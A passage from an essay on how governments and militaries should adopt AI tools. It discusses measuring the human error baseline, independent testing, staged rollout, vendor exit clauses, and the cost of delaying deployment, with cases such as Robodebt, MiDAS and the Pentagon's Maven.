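The strong system is five times as accurate, but more of its errors get through. Real catch rates could be much better than these. Still, research on older automation found more lapses when it was always highly accurate, and some staff reportedly expected Maven to warn them about outdated information before the strike on the school in Minab. Whether the strong system is an improvement depends on how many errors people would make working alone, which the table doesn't show. The system would halve errors if people would have made 30 per 1,000 cases, but increase them by half if people would have made 10.

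### Four remedies

Measuring the human baseline is the cheapest remedy and the one institutions most often skip. Even DEC didn't measure it when it tested XCON. The Swedish mammography trial measured it properly by comparing people who had the tool with people who didn't. Agencies should make this comparison early, before staff become unwilling to work without the tool, as many of METR's developers did.

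Independent testing often finds faults but rarely stops purchases, since the Secretary of Defense is allowed to buy a weapon that fails its tests. Giving testers the power to delay deployment would have helped with Robodebt, but it might also have kept the Predator out of Afghanistan in 2001. That power would do the most good if it applied to large-scale use and to systems whose errors harm people outside the institution, but not to small trials.

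Testers also have to keep up with new models. White House guidance recommends a permanent set of test cases that the vendor cannot see, which would let an agency check each new version in days. In a separate report, GAO urged the Pentagon to involve testers earlier, test in repeated rounds and keep asking users for their views. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the report's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

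Staged rollout suits technology that changes quickly. In the 1960s, the Army converted two divisions before the rest, after its all-at-once Pentomic reorganization had failed. Ukraine has cut its approval time for drones from a year or two to as little as two weeks. It can do so because the drones are cheap and their users can reject them. A soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." Each stage also needs a result, agreed in advance, that would end the project. Australia ran pilots before Robodebt but went ahead without properly evaluating them.

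Exit terms in contracts let an agency act on such a result. White House guidance tells agencies to include terms that prevent dependence on one vendor and to encourage bids that let them move their data and models elsewhere. Agencies need these terms. The Federal Emergency Management Agency could not share a damage-assessment program's results with state partners because it had not secured the data rights, and the Pentagon depended on one company, Anthropic, for its language model when the two fell out. But an institution that can leave a vendor may not want to, and many hospitals kept Epic's first sepsis model after a better one came out.

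### The cost of waiting

All of these remedies take time, and delay also causes harm. Steckler notes that the Pentagon took years to answer urgent requests for vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs, and that hundreds of Americans died in Iraq and Afghanistan as a result. The Council on Foreign Relations article *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* warns that treating AI as a subject for more research could leave a shrinking department with too few people to use the old methods and no tools for the new ones.

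A rough calculation shows when a test is worth the delay. Suppose a tool has an 80% chance of bringing one unit of benefit a month and a 20% chance of doing one unit of harm a month until someone stops it. A two-month trial that settles the question gives up 1.6 units of expected benefit (0.8 × 2). It prevents 0.2 units of expected harm for each month the harm would have lasted, so it is worthwhile only if that is more than eight months. If the harm were five times as large, the threshold would fall to 1.6 months.

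An analyst corrects a mislabeled truck in seconds, so a long trial would waste time. MiDAS accused people automatically for 22 months, and Robodebt's averaging lasted more than three years. Logs, appeals and published error counts let an institution correct mistakes faster, so an institution that has them can safely deploy AI sooner.
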